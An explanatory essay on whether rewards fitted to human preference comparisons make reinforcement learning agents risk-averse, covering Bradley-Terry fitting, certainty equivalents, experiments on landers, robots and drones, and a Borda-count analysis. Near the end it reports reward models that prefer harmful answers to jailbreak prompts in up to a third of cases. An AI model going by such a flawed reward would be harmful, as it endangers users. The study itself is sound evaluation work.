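# Do rewards learned from human preferences encode risk aversion, and when does it help?

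## What would it mean for a learned reward to be risk-averse?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to earn a high numerical score, called the reward. A designer can write the reward as a formula (a specified reward) or fit it to people's choices between pairs of behaviours (a preference-learned reward). Some developers who used preference-learned rewards report unusually careful agents, such as the simulated lunar lander with "more cautious" landings in Rapidata's *Landing the Lunar Lander with Human Feedback*. One explanation is that the people making the choices dislike risk and the reward reflects this. That seems plausible, since *Risk alignment in agentic AI systems*, a series of reports on the design of AI agents, notes that most people are at least moderately risk-averse. But risk aversion has an exact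 meaning in economics, and careful behaviour does not establish that a reward is risk-averse in that sense.

### Agents, rewards and returns

At each step, an agent observes its surroundings and takes an action. Its policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, or to probabilities of actions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a thermostat that can turn a heater on or off. The specified reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The thermostat switches the heater at random at first, but over many episodes it learns a policy of heating the room when it is cold.

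Training aims at the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count in the return. Most environments involve chance, so the same policy can earn different returns on different runs. Standard training maximises the average return, so it treats a sure return of 50 and an even chance of 100 or 0 as equally good, whether the reward came from a designer or from raters.

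### Fitting a reward to comparisons

A reward for a good backflip is hard to write, unlike the thermostat's, but most people recognise a good backflip when they see one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used such judgements to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari video games. A person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, called a tie or declined to compare. A neural network then learned to assign a reward to every step so that the preferred clips scored higher in total. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained the policy on the predicted rewards, and the improving policy supplied new clips for comparison. With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots performed close to those trained on the specified reward.

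The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If R(A) is the sum of predicted rewards over clip A, the chance that a person prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

which is a logistic function of the difference R(A) − R(B). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three points gives 95%. The network learns by minimising the cross-entropy loss over all recorded comparisons:

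loss = −Σ [μ(A) log P(A over B) + μ(B) log P(B over A)]

Here μ is 1 for the clip the person chose and 0 for the other, or one half for each in a tie. A comparison adds about 0.05 to the loss if the model gave the person's choice a 95% probability, and about 3 if it gave that choice 5%, so most of the correction comes from confident mistakes.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score changes no predicted choice, so the comparisons don't determine the zero point. The fit also gives every clip a score even if the raters' preferences were inconsistent. Lambert gives reasons to doubt that preferences are always consistent, since measured preferences can be circular and can shift with how an interface presents the options.

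The loop is much the same for language models. The rater compares two answers to the same prompt, the reward model gives each whole answer a single score, and the language model is the policy. Developers now use this as one of several training stages, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

### Risk aversion and the certainty equivalent

A person is risk-averse in money if she prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected value, for instance $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Expected utility theory, the standard account in economics, explains this preference with a utility function u, which assigns each amount of money a number representing how desirable it is. The value of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If u is concave, each further dollar adds less utility than the last, so a gamble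 has less value than receiving its expected payoff for certain. The philosopher Stefánsson stresses in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that the theory permits risk aversion in money but assumes risk neutrality in utility.

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that the agent values exactly as much. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, needed a precise target for language models that they were training to avoid long shots, and they used constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA:

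u(x) = −exp(−αx)

CE(X) = −(1/α) ln E[exp(−αX)]

A larger α means more risk aversion. With α set at 0.01 per dollar, an even chance of $100 or nothing gives an average exp(−0.01X) of 0.5 × 0.368 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.684, where X is the payoff in dollars. The natural logarithm of 0.684 is −0.38, and dividing by −0.01 gives a certainty equivalent of about $38. The agent therefore takes a sure $40 over the gamble, while a risk-neutral agent would gamble. It gambles rather than take a sure $5. That refusal is as informative as the acceptance, because an agent that took every sure amount might be ignoring the odds.

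The $12 between the gamble's average payoff and its certainty equivalent is the risk premium. Pratt's *Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (1964, reprinted 2013) relates this premium to a local measure of risk aversion, the curvature of utility divided by its slope. Under CARA, that measure equals α at every level of wealth. Existing wealth doesn't affect the agent's choices, because it multiplies all the utilities in a comparison by the same factor, which cancels. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which proposes training AI systems towards CARA, counts this as an advantage because the agent doesn't become more willing to gamble as it gets richer.

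The size of the stakes matters far more. At α = 0.01, an even chance of $1 is worth 49.9 cents, which is almost risk-neutral. An even chance of $10,000 is worth about $69, and so is an even chance of any larger prize. The economist Matthew Rabin proved a more general result, which Stefánsson reviews. An expected-utility maximiser who refuses an even bet to lose $100 or win $105 at every level of wealth must also refuse an even bet to lose $2,000 or win any sum at all. A utility curve fitted to small gambles therefore predicts extreme risk aversion for large ones.

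In reinforcement learning, the return takes the place of utility. Standard training makes the agent risk-neutral in its return, but the agent can still be risk-averse in another quantity, such as money or fuel, if the return is a concave function of that quantity. A reward by itself can be risk-averse only in this sense, so a claim that a reward is risk-averse must specify the quantity to be meaningful.

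Even then, a concave curve can reflect two different motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes two coffee drinkers who prefer one cup to a coin flip between none and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy it as much as the first but cares a great deal about a guaranteed minimum. Expected utility theory represents both with the same curve. In a trained agent, the first motive can be encoded in the reward and the second in the rule that training uses to combine good and bad outcomes.

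### Four sources of caution

An agent is cautious if it takes slower, safer or less committal actions, whatever the reason. In a hypothetical example, a delivery robot can reach its goal through a narrow gap beside people or by a longer detour. The detour always gives a return of 90. The gap gives 100 if the robot hits no one and −1,900 if it hits someone, which happens once in a thousand runs. The gap's average return is 98, so a standard agent, which maximises average return, goes through it. Any one of four changes would make it take the detour instead.

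The reward might score the dangerous state lower. If a collision loses the agent 19,900 points, the gap averages 80 points, less than the detour. The agent is still risk-neutral in its return, and it avoids the gap because a collision is now worse. Omissions in a reward can have a similar effect. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start of training on the video game Pong, the learned reward captured only part of the true one, and the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score any, which led to very long rallies. This play resulted from what the learned reward left out, though an observer might call it risk-averse.

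The objective might instead penalise spread in the return. Suppose training maximises the average over the worst 1% of runs, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR). A tenth of those runs are collisions and the average over all of them is −100, so the robot takes the detour. Entropic risk, the certainty equivalent under exponential utility, also assigns a lower value to a spread-out return. Penalising spread in the return is risk aversion in the strict sense, and a designer can add it to any reward, specified or learned.

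Third, the agent's model of the world may be unreliable, and the training method may allow for that. Stefánsson follows the economist Frank Knight in distinguishing risk, where the probabilities are known (as in roulette), from uncertainty, where they are not (as in a bet on a football match). If the designer knows only that the collision rate is between one in a thousand and one in a hundred, robust control picks the action that does best under the worst of those rates. At one in a hundred, the gap averages 80. Better data on how people move would narrow the range and make the agent less cautious without changing its reward.

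Finally, training might hold the agent close to its earlier behaviour. Lambert explains that developers who train language models on a learned reward commonly subtract a penalty equal to a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the starting policy's. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the starting odds between two actions by exp(gain/β), where the gain is the difference in their average returns. If the robot began by taking the gap once in a hundred runs and β is 4, the gain of 8 points raises that to only about seven in a hundred. The robot still mostly avoids the gap, even though the reward favours it, because the penalty keeps it close to its starting policy.

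These sources can also become hard to tell apart when a reward is fitted. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, consider raters who give rare disasters more weight than their probability warrants. A learner that assumes raters average over outcomes may be able to explain such choices only by distorting the scores. If raters overweight a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision, the learned reward then scores the collision itself as worse than they do, perhaps at −19,900 rather than −1,900. That reward could match their choices at the odds they saw but be wrong at other odds. Tung and colleagues' results fit this account, though so far only with simulated raters. They also observe that standard comparisons often show single, fixed trajectories, whereas a real robot's action leads to a range of possible outcomes.

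### A weak and a strong hypothesis

The claim that preference learning makes agents risk-averse has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that agents trained on a preference-learned reward act more carefully than agents trained on a specified reward for the same task. The strong form is that the learned reward encodes an attitude to risk that holds in new situations, including ones that differ in kind from the training data (out of distribution). Any of the four sources could make the weak form true while the strong form is false. The strong form could also be true while the weak form is false, because a designer who specifies an enormous crash penalty may get a more cautious agent than any rater would have produced.

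Testing the weak form requires comparing two agents that share an environment, a learning algorithm and a training budget, and differ only in their reward. The comparison should use concrete measures, such as landing speed, clearance from obstacles or crash rate. Each agent should be trained more than once, since Christiano and colleagues found training on learned rewards less stable than training on the true reward. The agents also need similar success rates, because one that has not mastered a task can look careful when it is merely incompetent. The instructions to raters must be neutral about speed and safety, because raters who are asked to favour slow movement will produce slow agents whatever they feel about risk.

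The strong form requires more, starting with gambles whose odds are known. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered language models a 50% chance of 20 tokens against sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens. They repeated each choice 50 times to find the certainty equivalent, the sure amount at which a model was indifferent between the two. They then reworded the question, swapped the order of the options and added irrelevant remarks. A real attitude to risk should stay the same through these changes. It is less clear that it should also stay the same across money, computer hardware and realistic stories, because a sensible agent might treat those differently, but an attitude that changes with every topic predicts little. The researchers note two limits that apply to any such test. A certainty equivalent mixes dislike of risk with a low value for large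 amounts, as with the coffee drinkers, and answers about lotteries may not predict what a model does when it acts as an agent.

Tests need to check the degree of risk aversion as well as its direction. Dhoot and colleagues included gambles close to the point of indifference and others that only an over-cautious agent would refuse. They also replaced numerical odds with words such as "likely" and had models act through a software tool instead of picking from a menu, which helps separate a general disposition from a memorised answer format. Tests also need to vary the stakes. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a model risk-averse on low-stakes gambles and tested whether the aversion carried over to astronomically high stakes.

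Both of those studies instilled risk aversion on purpose. A reward fitted to ordinary human preferences has no target α, so the experimenter has to estimate α from the agent's choices on some gambles and test whether the estimate predicts its choices on others. The experimenter should also give the same gambles to the model from before preference training, since any risk aversion it already had cannot have come from the learned reward.

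## Do agents trained on human comparisons act more carefully than agents trained on a written reward?

Several experiments with simulated robots appear to support the weak hypothesis, that rewards learned from human preferences produce more careful agents than written rewards do. None of them measures caution while varying only the source of the reward. In some, the researchers told raters to favour careful behaviour. In others, the written reward left out something that almost any observer would want, such as a robot staying on its feet. Human comparisons have also produced agents that crashed or flew stunts.

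### Asking raters for slow landings

The most direct report of learned caution comes from Rapidata, a company that sells human labelling. It ran and wrote up the experiment itself to show that its service can train agents from human comparisons. The agent learned lunar lander, a standard reinforcement learning task in which a simulated craft starts at the top of the screen with a random push and must land on a pad between two flags. The terrain changes with each attempt. Rapidata collected 500 comparisons of short clips at the start and 200 more after every 500,000 training steps, for a total of 4,300 over 10 million steps. Training did not use the environment's built-in reward. By the end, the craft consistently landed slowly.

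Rapidata plotted the learned reward for firing the main engine while the craft was falling, and found that it was high near the ground, where braking prevents a crash. This reward grew over the second half of training, which the company says made the landings at the end more cautious. A half-trained agent can also be slow, but this one was rewarded for braking.

The raters, however, had instructions to favour it too. Rapidata asked them which craft was more likely to "land on the legs slowly and without being tilted in flight". It first trained them on seven example pairs with known answers, and they had to do well on these before rating real clips. Rapidata thinks the word "slowly" probably explains the safer landings. The raters also had to predict how each craft would land, so their answers may partly reflect how skilled they thought the pilot was.

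Christiano and colleagues used the same method to produce both aggressive and restrained driving in Enduro, an Atari game, by changing the labelling instructions. For one agent, they told raters to reward passing as many cars as possible. That agent did better than one trained on the game's own score, because raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking. For the other, the researchers did the labelling themselves and rewarded avoiding both passing and being passed. After about 1,300 comparisons, this agent stayed almost exactly level with other cars for much of the game.

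Rapidata never trained a lander on the built-in reward for comparison. It conjectured that such an agent would probably behave like its own agent three-quarters of the way through training, because the built-in reward discourages use of the main engine. This is less obvious given that the built-in reward, as described in Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* documentation, already favours slow flight. The reward increases as the craft slows down or approaches the pad, and decreases as the craft tilts. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points. Each frame of firing subtracts 0.3 points for the main engine and 0.03 for a side engine. A crash subtracts 100 points and a safe landing adds 100.

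The exact formula shows that it does so only weakly. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, give it for an earlier version of the environment. Apart from fuel and the final outcome, the reward at each step is the change since the previous step in

−100 × (distance + speed + tilt) + 10 × (legs on the ground)

Without discounting, these changes add up over a whole flight to the final value minus the starting value. A craft that drops fast and brakes late loses points as it speeds up and regains them as it brakes. Apart from fuel, it ends with the same total as a craft that descends gently. The gentle descent usually burns more fuel because the engine has to hold the craft up for longer.

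Suppose a gentler descent fires the main engine for 100 extra frames, which lowers the written reward by 30 points. A safe landing is worth 200 points more than a crash, so the extra braking raises the expected reward only if it cuts the chance of crashing by more than 15 percentage points. An agent that already lands safely 95% of the time can cut that chance by at most 5 percentage points, so it does better without the extra braking. Rapidata's conjecture is therefore plausible, but the explanation has nothing to do with attitudes to risk. A risk-neutral agent would behave as Rapidata describes, because the written reward penalizes slow descent and the learned reward was fitted to the choices of people who had been asked to favor it.

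### Adding a human reward to a written one

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on the written reward alone and reported success rates in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. Their simulated off-road robot must reach a goal among obstacles, and its movements are partly random. Human annotators compared 350 pairs of paths, each pair with the same start, goal and obstacles. They also ticked the reasons for their choices, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". A neural network learned to predict both the choices and the reasons.

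The researchers then trained one robot on the specified reward and another on the specified reward plus 0.2 times the reward learned from humans. In four obstacle layouts that neither had seen, the robot with the learned reward reached the goal without a collision in 77.5% of runs (standard deviation 5.7 percentage points), against 67.5% (4.2) for the other. Their average path lengths were almost the same, at 10.92 and 11.02. In one illustrated example, the robot with the learned reward also stays farther from an obstacle. The researchers picked their examples from successful runs, though, and give no average clearance for the robot trained on the specified reward alone.

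This experiment cannot isolate the effect of human comparisons because the human reward was added to the specified one. The specified reward already penalised collisions and nearness to obstacles, so adding a second reward that also favours clearance gave clearance more weight in the total. The researchers might have achieved the same by raising the original penalty. A robot with a retuned penalty would have been a useful third case.

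Nayak and colleagues also varied how they fitted the human reward. In some versions the network learned from the reasons as well as the choices. In some they added a smoothing term, which discourages rewards that are very large or change abruptly from one step to the next. Three annotators then compared the resulting paths without knowing which robot had produced them. With the human reward at a weight of 0.2, the results were:

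| Human reward fitted to | Success | Clearance from obstacles | Chosen by annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 65.0% | 1.78 | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 68.3% | 2.01 | 66.6% |
| Choices, with smoothing | 81.7% | 2.05 | 81.8% |
| Choices and reasons, with smoothing | 73.3% | 2.18 | 80.0% |

The first row shows ordinary preference learning, which did no better than the 67.5% of the specified reward alone. At a weight of 0.1 it reached 66.7%. Human choices alone therefore brought no visible gain in this task, at least with only 350 of them. Clearance widened when the researchers added reasons or smoothing. The reasons are a fairly direct instruction, since an annotator who ticks "safe clearance" tells the network which feature of the path to reward. Smoothing widened clearance about as much, although it adds no information about people.

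The robot with the widest clearance also succeeded less often than the one with a clearance of 2.05. We can't tell why from the success rate, because it counts both collisions and failures to arrive in time as failures. A robot that stays far from every obstacle could have fewer collisions but fail more often overall because it runs out of time.

Wide clearance is weak evidence of risk aversion, because a risk-neutral robot should also leave a margin, like the delivery robot with the larger collision penalty, and should get better at this as it learns. If a robot succeeds more often and keeps a wider clearance, the added reward could just have made the task easier to learn.

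### What the written reward leaves out

An older experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of human judgement. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) mainly studied which clips to show raters, but they also trained two agents to control Cheetah, a simulated running robot. Both agents used the same learning method, and each learned from 100 comparisons. The researchers judged the clips for one agent themselves. For the other, a program always chose the clip with the higher specified reward, which is proportional to forward speed up to 10 metres per second.

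The robot trained on human labels ran more naturally, while the other was more aggressive and sometimes rolled over. Hu and colleagues attribute this to posture, which the specified reward doesn't measure. Given a clip of the robot standing still and one of it lying back while still moving forward a little, the program ranks the second higher, but people typically don't. They show the difference in video frames and don't count falls, so its size is unknown. It may also be due more to this particular formula than to specified rewards in general. In the same set of environments, the specified rewards for two other robots, Walker and Quadruped, include a term for an upright torso. Adding one to Cheetah's reward might well have stopped the rolling without any human labels.

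In 2017, Christiano and colleagues saw something similar with Ant, a four-legged robot. Training on human labels produced a higher score than training on labels computed from the specified reward, even though the score was calculated with that reward. They had told raters to prioritize standing upright and use speed only to break ties, and they believe this instruction made the task easier to learn. The specified reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but the bonus was less useful. The result comes from a single training run with human labels, compared with an average of five runs for each alternative. The score also measures how well the robot performed the task, not how carefully it moved. For Cheetah, the researchers told raters that the robot should move right "as fast as possible".

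Rewards can also differ because raters cannot see everything that a formula can measure. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties for large torques from their specified rewards because a person watching a clip cannot see torque. If they had kept those penalties, the two kinds of agent would have differed in effort for a reason unrelated to caution. The lunar lander has the same problem with fuel, which Rapidata's question to raters didn't mention. A learned reward that ignores effort does not penalize braking, so the agent lands more softly. It does not penalize acceleration either, so in a race it could produce a less careful agent.

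### Comparisons that produced crashes and stunts

Bewley and Lecue trained the lunar lander twice on the choices of a single rater, one of the researchers. Their method groups situations by features such as height and speed and gives each group one reward, so researchers can see what the agent has learned to seek. Each run used about 600 comparisons. In the first, the rater made all of them during the first 100 of 200 training episodes, after which the reward stayed fixed. That reward was high whenever the craft was near the ground, whatever its vertical speed, and the agent learned to come down fast and crash.

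In the second run, Bewley and Lecue spread the same number of comparisons over 190 episodes. The learned reward was positive for a slow descent and negative for anything faster than 0.55 in the environment's units. The agent slowed down as it approached the ground and landed softly. They attribute this to the rater having more time to react to what the agent was doing. Presumably a rater can express a dislike of hard landings only once the clips contain landings to compare.

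The rater, the task and the number of labels were the same in both runs, so someone who saw only the second agent might wrongly attribute its caution to the rater's temperament. With one run of each kind, some of the difference could be chance. Even so, the first run is a clear example of a reward learned from preferences that left out what makes Rapidata's lander look careful.

Bewley and Lecue also ran an online survey in which 62 people each made ten comparisons between lander clips. The clips came from an agent that was learning from the built-in reward, and participants relied on their own understanding of the task. Agents trained on a reward learned from these comparisons scored almost as well on the built-in reward as agents trained on comparisons that a program had derived from the built-in reward. Of these experiments, this is the closest to a neutral test, and it suggests that ordinary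 people's idea of a good landing is much like the designer's. It doesn't rule out a modest increase in caution, because a slightly softer touchdown, unlike long extra braking, would not have noticeably lowered the agents' scores, and Bewley and Lecue do not report touchdown speeds.

Preference learning can also produce behaviour that isn't careful. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025), one annotator taught a simulated drone to fly continuous vertical loops. The annotator gave usable answers for 1,000 of 1,064 pairs of clips, and the whole process took less than five hours. The annotator then taught it a vertical figure of eight, for which the researchers had written no reward. The researchers transferred the learned policies to a real 220-gram drone, which flew the manoeuvres without further training.

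The loops also had a written reward, which favoured speed around a circle, up to a cap, and penalised leaving the plane of the circle or giving jerky commands. Excluding ties, the annotator agreed with this reward on only 60.7% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Merk and colleagues point to smoothness, timing and style as things that formulas leave out. The annotator may have wanted a calmer loop than the formula favoured or a wilder one, so the figure doesn't show that people reward daring when they judge acrobatics. The task itself is dangerous, and the experiment shows that a reward fitted to human choices has no built-in tendency towards tame behaviour and will favour flying a drone upside down if people want that.

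### A clean test

The lunar lander would suit a proper test, because it is cheap to run, involves chance and already has a specified reward. The experimenter would train four groups of agents:

| Group | Source of the reward | Comparison of interest |
|---|---|---|
| A | The built-in formula | Baseline |
| B | Comparisons made by a program that applies the formula | With A: the effect of learning from comparisons |
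| C | Human comparisons with neutral instructions | With B: the effect of human judgement |
| D | Human comparisons with a request for slow landings | With C: the effect of the wording |

Group B matters because a reward fitted to a few thousand comparisons is an approximation, and its errors could themselves make an agent timid or reckless. Christiano and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and Bewley and Lecue all used this kind of control, with comparisons generated by a program, but none combined it with both neutral instructions and a measure of caution.

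Raters in group C would be told the task but not how to perform it, with an instruction such as "choose the better attempt to land between the flags". They would also need to be told whether to judge only what happens in the clip, as Christiano and colleagues told their raters, or what is likely to happen next, as Rapidata did. Fuel should either be shown on the screen or be left out of the built-in formula. Otherwise, groups A and B would be saving something that the raters in group C could not see. Raters should supply comparisons throughout training, given what happened to Bewley and Lecue's first lander.

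The groups must share the same learning algorithm, including details that seem to have little to do with caution. Merk and colleagues add a bonus to the reward wherever their reward networks disagree, which sends the agent into unfamiliar situations. Bewley and Lecue choose pairs for comparison that tend to expose overrated behaviour, and they describe the resulting reward as conservative. Either choice could make an agent more or less cautious even if people's preferences stayed the same.

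To match the groups on skill, the experimenter could compare agents at the point in training when each first lands on the pad within a time limit in, say, 95% of attempts. With the time limit, hovering above the pad forever counts as a failure. Rapidata's lander became more cautious in the last quarter of its training, so a fully trained agent and a less trained one could differ in caution even if both had the same reward.

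For each agent, the experimenter would record touchdown speed, fuel use and crashes over many landings, and report the spread as well as the average. Two craft might both touch down at an average speed of 0.3. If one always lands between 0.2 and 0.4, and the other usually lands at 0.2 but occasionally hits the ground at 1.0, only the first has avoided bad outcomes. A thousand landings per agent is too few to tell a crash rate of 2% from one of 1%, since the standard error of the difference is about half a percentage point. With ten thousand landings, it falls to less than 0.2 percentage points. Each training run in groups C and D also needs its own set of human labels, because most of the experiments above relied on a single run with human labels or a single set of them.

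An experimenter could test whether human comparisons make the lander more careful, and whether the learned reward is risk-averse, by adding a choice between two pads and showing raters the points for each. A smooth pad always gives 80 points. A rough pad gives 100 for a landing and −100 for a crash, and the experimenter varies the chance of a crash. An agent that is risk-neutral in points should pick the rough pad until that chance reaches 10%.

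Suppose the agents in group B do switch at about 10%, but those in group C switch at 3%, when the rough pad is still worth 94 points on average. There are two obvious explanations. The raters may think a crash is worse than −100. A value of about −567 would account for the switch, since 0.97 × 100 − 0.03 × 567 is 80. Or the learned reward may be concave in points across the whole scale, like a CARA utility with α of about 0.011 per point.

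The two explanations predict different switching points when the smooth pad is worth less. If it gives 0 points, an agent that only scores crashes as worse should switch at a crash chance of 15%, and one with the CARA curve at about 25%. An agent that is risk-neutral in points should not switch until 50%. All four groups maximise average return, so the training rule adds no risk aversion, and any difference between where B and C switch must come from their learned rewards.

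## What can comparisons teach a reward about risk?

In the two-pad test, raters would see how many points each landing earned. In ordinary comparisons they see no scores, so any attitude to risk can affect the reward only through their choices. By the end of a clip, the rater knows whether the craft crashed, so she judges an outcome, whereas risk aversion concerns choices made before the outcome is known.

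### Why the order of outcomes is not enough

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. An agent can play safe and score 0, or take a risk that wins a prize half the time and loses 10 points the other half. With a prize of 11 points, the risk is worth 0.5 points on average, so a risk-neutral agent should take it. With a prize of 9, it is worth −0.5, so the agent should play safe. But a rater who compares finished clips and always picks the higher score will rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing in both cases, so no number of such comparisons can show whether the prize is 11 or 9. A cautious rater and a reckless one would also give identical answers, because both would rank the three outcomes in this order.

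A choice between gambles depends on the order of the outcomes and on how far apart they are. The Bradley–Terry model infers a wider gap in score the more often raters agree that one clip is better. In principle, this could reveal the size of the prize. Raters who followed the model exactly would prefer playing safe to a win about 17 times in a million if the prize were 11, and about 123 times in a million if it were 9. Telling these rates apart would take tens of thousands of comparisons, and the answer would be right only if real raters made mistakes exactly as the model assumes.

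Smaller gaps are easier to estimate, and they can make an agent look risk-averse. Suppose raters compare lunar landings at touchdown speeds of 0, 1 and 2. The agent must then choose between a sure landing at speed 1 and an even chance of speed 0 or 2. Its choice depends on how consistent the raters were about each pair:

| Raters who prefer 0 to 1 | Raters who prefer 1 to 2 | Fitted scores for 0, 1 and 2 | Average score of the gamble | Agent's choice |
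|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 95% | 0, −1, −4 | −2 | Sure speed of 1 |
| 73% | 73% | 0, −1, −2 | −1 | Indifferent |
| 95% | 73% | 0, −3, −4 | −2 | Gamble |

All three agents are neutral towards the score itself, but the first is risk-averse in speed, because its reward is concave in speed, and the third is risk-seeking. The raters never compared gambles. They may have agreed more about the second pair in the first row because they mind a hard landing far more than a moderate one, or because the difference was easier to see, for instance if the craft bounced. Only the first explanation concerns their attitude to risk, and the percentages would be the same under both.

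### How comparisons can hide a rare disaster

Comparisons can also push an agent towards danger. Imagine a warehouse robot that can cut a corner at speed. In 99% of cases this saves time and is worth +1. In the other 1% the robot brings down a shelf, which is worth −1,000. The slow route is always worth 0. The expected value of cutting the corner is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −9.01

so even a risk-neutral robot should take the slow route. But a rater who compares finished clips prefers the fast one 99% of the time.

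Suppose the reward depends only on the action, and let d be the score for cutting the corner minus the score for the slow route. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that the corner wins with probability σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). The average loss per comparison is

−0.99 ln σ(d) − 0.01 ln(1 − σ(d))

The derivative of the loss with respect to d is σ(d) − 0.99, so the loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.99, which gives d = ln(0.99/0.01) = ln 99, or about 4.6. The robot learns to cut the corner. The 1,000-point penalty for an accident doesn't enter the calculation, so the fit would be the same if the penalty were 2 points or a million.

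The error reverses if the rare outcome is good. An action that loses 1 point in 99% of cases and gains 1,000 in the rest has an expected value of +9.01, but it loses 99% of its comparisons with doing nothing and gets a learned reward 4.6 points lower. The same raters and the same method would produce an agent that ignores rare disasters and passes up rare windfalls. The agent would look risk-averse if it were tested only on unlikely large gains.

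It is fairly common for a reward to leave out the outcome. A chatbot's reward model scores the text of an answer, while a user's rating may depend on how the advice worked out. A robot's reward may use sensor readings that don't show that a shelf is loose.

Adding the outcome to the reward's inputs helps only if the scores end up the right distance apart. If the slow route scores 0, the robot avoids the corner only if the accident's score is more than 99 times as far below 0 as the time saving's score is above it. Raters always prefer the time saving to the slow route and the slow route to the accident, so their choices put no upper limit on either gap, and the sizes of the gaps depend on how the reward is fitted. For example, with 1,000 comparisons, ten of which show an accident, and a common penalty on large scores (half the sum of their squares), the time saving scores about 5.2 and the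 accident about −1.6. The accident would need to score around −520 for the robot to avoid the corner. The accident gets the smaller gap because it is rare in the data. With only 100 clips of the corner, there is a 37% chance that none of them shows an accident.

### Preference learning as a vote

The corner is a special case of a general result in Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), *Distributional Preference Learning*. Hidden context is their term for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward, such as luck, the rater's identity, a momentary lapse, or the criterion she used. They prove that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count, which is an option's average probability of beating each of the others in the set. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival a voter ranks lower.

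The proof uses the fact that, when the training loss is at its minimum, each option's predicted wins against all the others add up to its observed wins, apart from the effect of the penalty on large scores. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the option with the higher average win rate must have the higher score. How much an option wins by makes no difference. In effect, the fit replaces each outcome's value with its rank among the available options, so a loss of 1,000 counts as last place, just as a loss of 2 would.

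One simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how this can imitate risk aversion. The options are numbers from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 is worth exactly its number. A hidden coin flip decides whether the options from 0.8 up are all worth twice their number or all worth nothing, so their average value is also their number. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda count and differed from the average values.

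The size of the distortion follows from their set-up. Option 0.9 is an even chance of 1.8 or 0. When it yields 1.8, it beats 90% of the options. When it yields 0, it ties with the risky fifth of the set and loses to everything else, which counts as beating 10%. Its Borda count is therefore 50%. A sure 0.4 has the same count because it always beats the 40% of options below it and beats the risky fifth half the time. The learned reward thus ranks a gamble with an average of 0.9 no higher than a sure 0.4. An experimenter who measured this certainty equivalent would report strong risk aversion, although the simulated raters only picked whichever option had turned out better. A different set of options would give a different certainty equivalent, because an option's Borda count depends on the options it is compared with.

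Hidden context is often harmless. If it adds random noise that is independent and equally spread for every option, the fitted scores rank the options by their average value, under mild conditions. This result doesn't cover cases where one option is riskier than another, which are the cases that matter here. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no learning method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons affected by hidden context, even with unlimited data.

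The Borda result assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a reward that can take any shape. Real training departs from these assumptions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of work that combines voting theory with machine learning, cites Dai and Fleisig's (2024) objection that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model has a vast range of possible answers and changes while the data come in. The Borda count is therefore best seen as showing the direction in which a fitted reward tends to err.

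### Ranking answers by their worst plausible score

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and the other, called categorical, predicts a probability for each of several fixed score levels. A developer can then rank answers by a low percentile of the distribution, such as the first, which penalises answers on which the data conflict.

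They tested this on comparisons that Anthropic collected for training chatbots. In half of these, raters chose the more helpful answer, and in the other half the more harmless one, but the model's input did not include which criterion applied. They then gave the model pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm.

| Reward model | Ranks answers by | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
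|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance | First percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical | First percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both versions that predicted a spread did worse than the standard model when they ranked answers by the average. The improvement came from ranking answers by the low end of the spread, with little or no loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons ranked the harmful answer higher just 3.7% of the time, but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

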